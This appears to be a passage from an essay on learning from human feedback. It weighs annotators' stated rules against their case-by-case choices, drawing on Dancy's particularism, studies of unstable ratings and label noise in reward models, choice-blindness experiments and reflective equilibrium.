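Dancy can answer that the list of exceptions may never end. Even if we consider only conditions that involve two features, 100 features give 4,950 pairs, and no annotator will state a rule about each. But people don't need to list every exception in advance if they can add one whenever a rule gives the wrong result.

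Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a different objection to Dancy's conclusion. They argue that people learn to apply moral words to new cases after encountering only a limited number of examples, so the cases must share a pattern. This is a good reason to expect that a machine could learn the pattern too. However, it doesn't show that anyone can put the pattern into words, and instance-level feedback has a clear advantage when people can recognise a preference but not state it.

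Holism is also a problem for choices between instances. Someone who picks the funnier of two birthday messages hasn't shown whether they want jokes in a condolence message. A learner trained only on birthday messages would wrongly infer that they do, just as it would if told "I like jokes". The general statement is riskier mainly because it seems to cover cases the speaker never considered.

### Verdicts on cases are unstable too

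Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the judgements used to train language models don't express real preferences. Annotators may have no opinion about an answer but rate it because the task requires a rating. They may also form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out to them.

In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

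These inconsistencies don't average out, because less consistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, so the verdicts depend on whom the designer includes. This doesn't show that the remaining annotators are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing people would improve a reward model. Their study used ratings of single items, and they acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task.

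Unstable comparisons can do damage that hardly shows up in accuracy, the usual test. Wu trained reward models on a preference dataset after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated the gap, whereas reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People probably judge close pairs least consistently.

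General judgements may not be any less stable than concrete ones. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated concrete issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked people to explain their answers.

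People noticed 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals of concrete issues, including reversals they reported suspecting only afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant. People noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed almost a third when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. A designer therefore can't assume that a principle is more settled than a verdict on a concrete issue just because it is more general.

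### When a rule and a verdict conflict

Suppose an annotator says that short answers are better and then picks the longer of two answers about a medicine. A model learning from this feedback can treat either the choice as a mistake or the rule as too simple.

People often state a rule to correct their own habits, which is a reason to give it weight even when their choices conflict with it. An annotator who knows that long answers look impressive may sincerely want the system to ignore length. If the annotator's choices always overrode that rule, the reward model would learn the habit the annotator was trying to correct. A rule also applies equally whether the annotator is fresh or tired.

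The argument for trusting the verdict over the stated rule is that the annotator had the whole answer in view when choosing. The longer answer may have included a warning about a dangerous interaction, which the annotator hadn't thought of when stating the rule. A learner that followed the rule would remove that warning. On Dancy's view, good judgement works the way the annotator's choice did, and the rule is only a rough summary of it.

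A designer can often find out which explanation is right by asking the annotator again. If the annotator picks the other answer when the two swap positions on the screen, or when a rewrite removes only the padding, the first choice is weak evidence against the rule. If the annotator keeps picking the longer answer and can point to the warning, the rule needs an exception. This requires extra questions, so it makes most sense for conflicts that would affect many cases.

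Which judgement should prevail also depends on why the designers are asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, in which case the designers can overrule both an annotator's rule and their choice. They may provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is harmful, in which case the more reliable judgement should count for more. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

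Authority doesn't settle the conflict by itself, because people can exercise it at either level. Coyne's examples include asking whether the system should be able to produce a particular output, and asking a community representative how to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. If the same people's answers to the two questions conflict, someone still has to decide which answer takes precedence. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of annotation and choosing the appropriate role for each. A company might then let experts overrule a popular rule about medical accuracy, but not a representative group's decision about what is offensive.

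Another option is to show people the conflict and let them change either judgement. Neither has priority at the start, so the annotator could add "unless the extra length contains a safety warning" to the rule, or decide that the longer answer wasn't better after all. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and verdicts fit together after the person has used each to correct the other.

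In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows the decisions behind a language model's possible answers. After comparing four sample answers, some participants described how an assistant should respond to a controversial or risky request. They rewrote the description after exploring those decisions with the tool. Participants said the tool helped them understand the decisions. But the study had only 15 participants across three subject areas, and people's satisfaction with a revised description doesn't show that it will give better results on new requests.

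Revision can also create a preference instead of uncovering one. Wu describes earlier experiments in which people who accepted a face swapped for the one they had chosen preferred it in later choices, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. An annotator who is shown a conflict might likewise adopt whichever side the screen presents as their own. Showing the rule and the choice together, without suggesting which one is the mistake, would reduce this risk.
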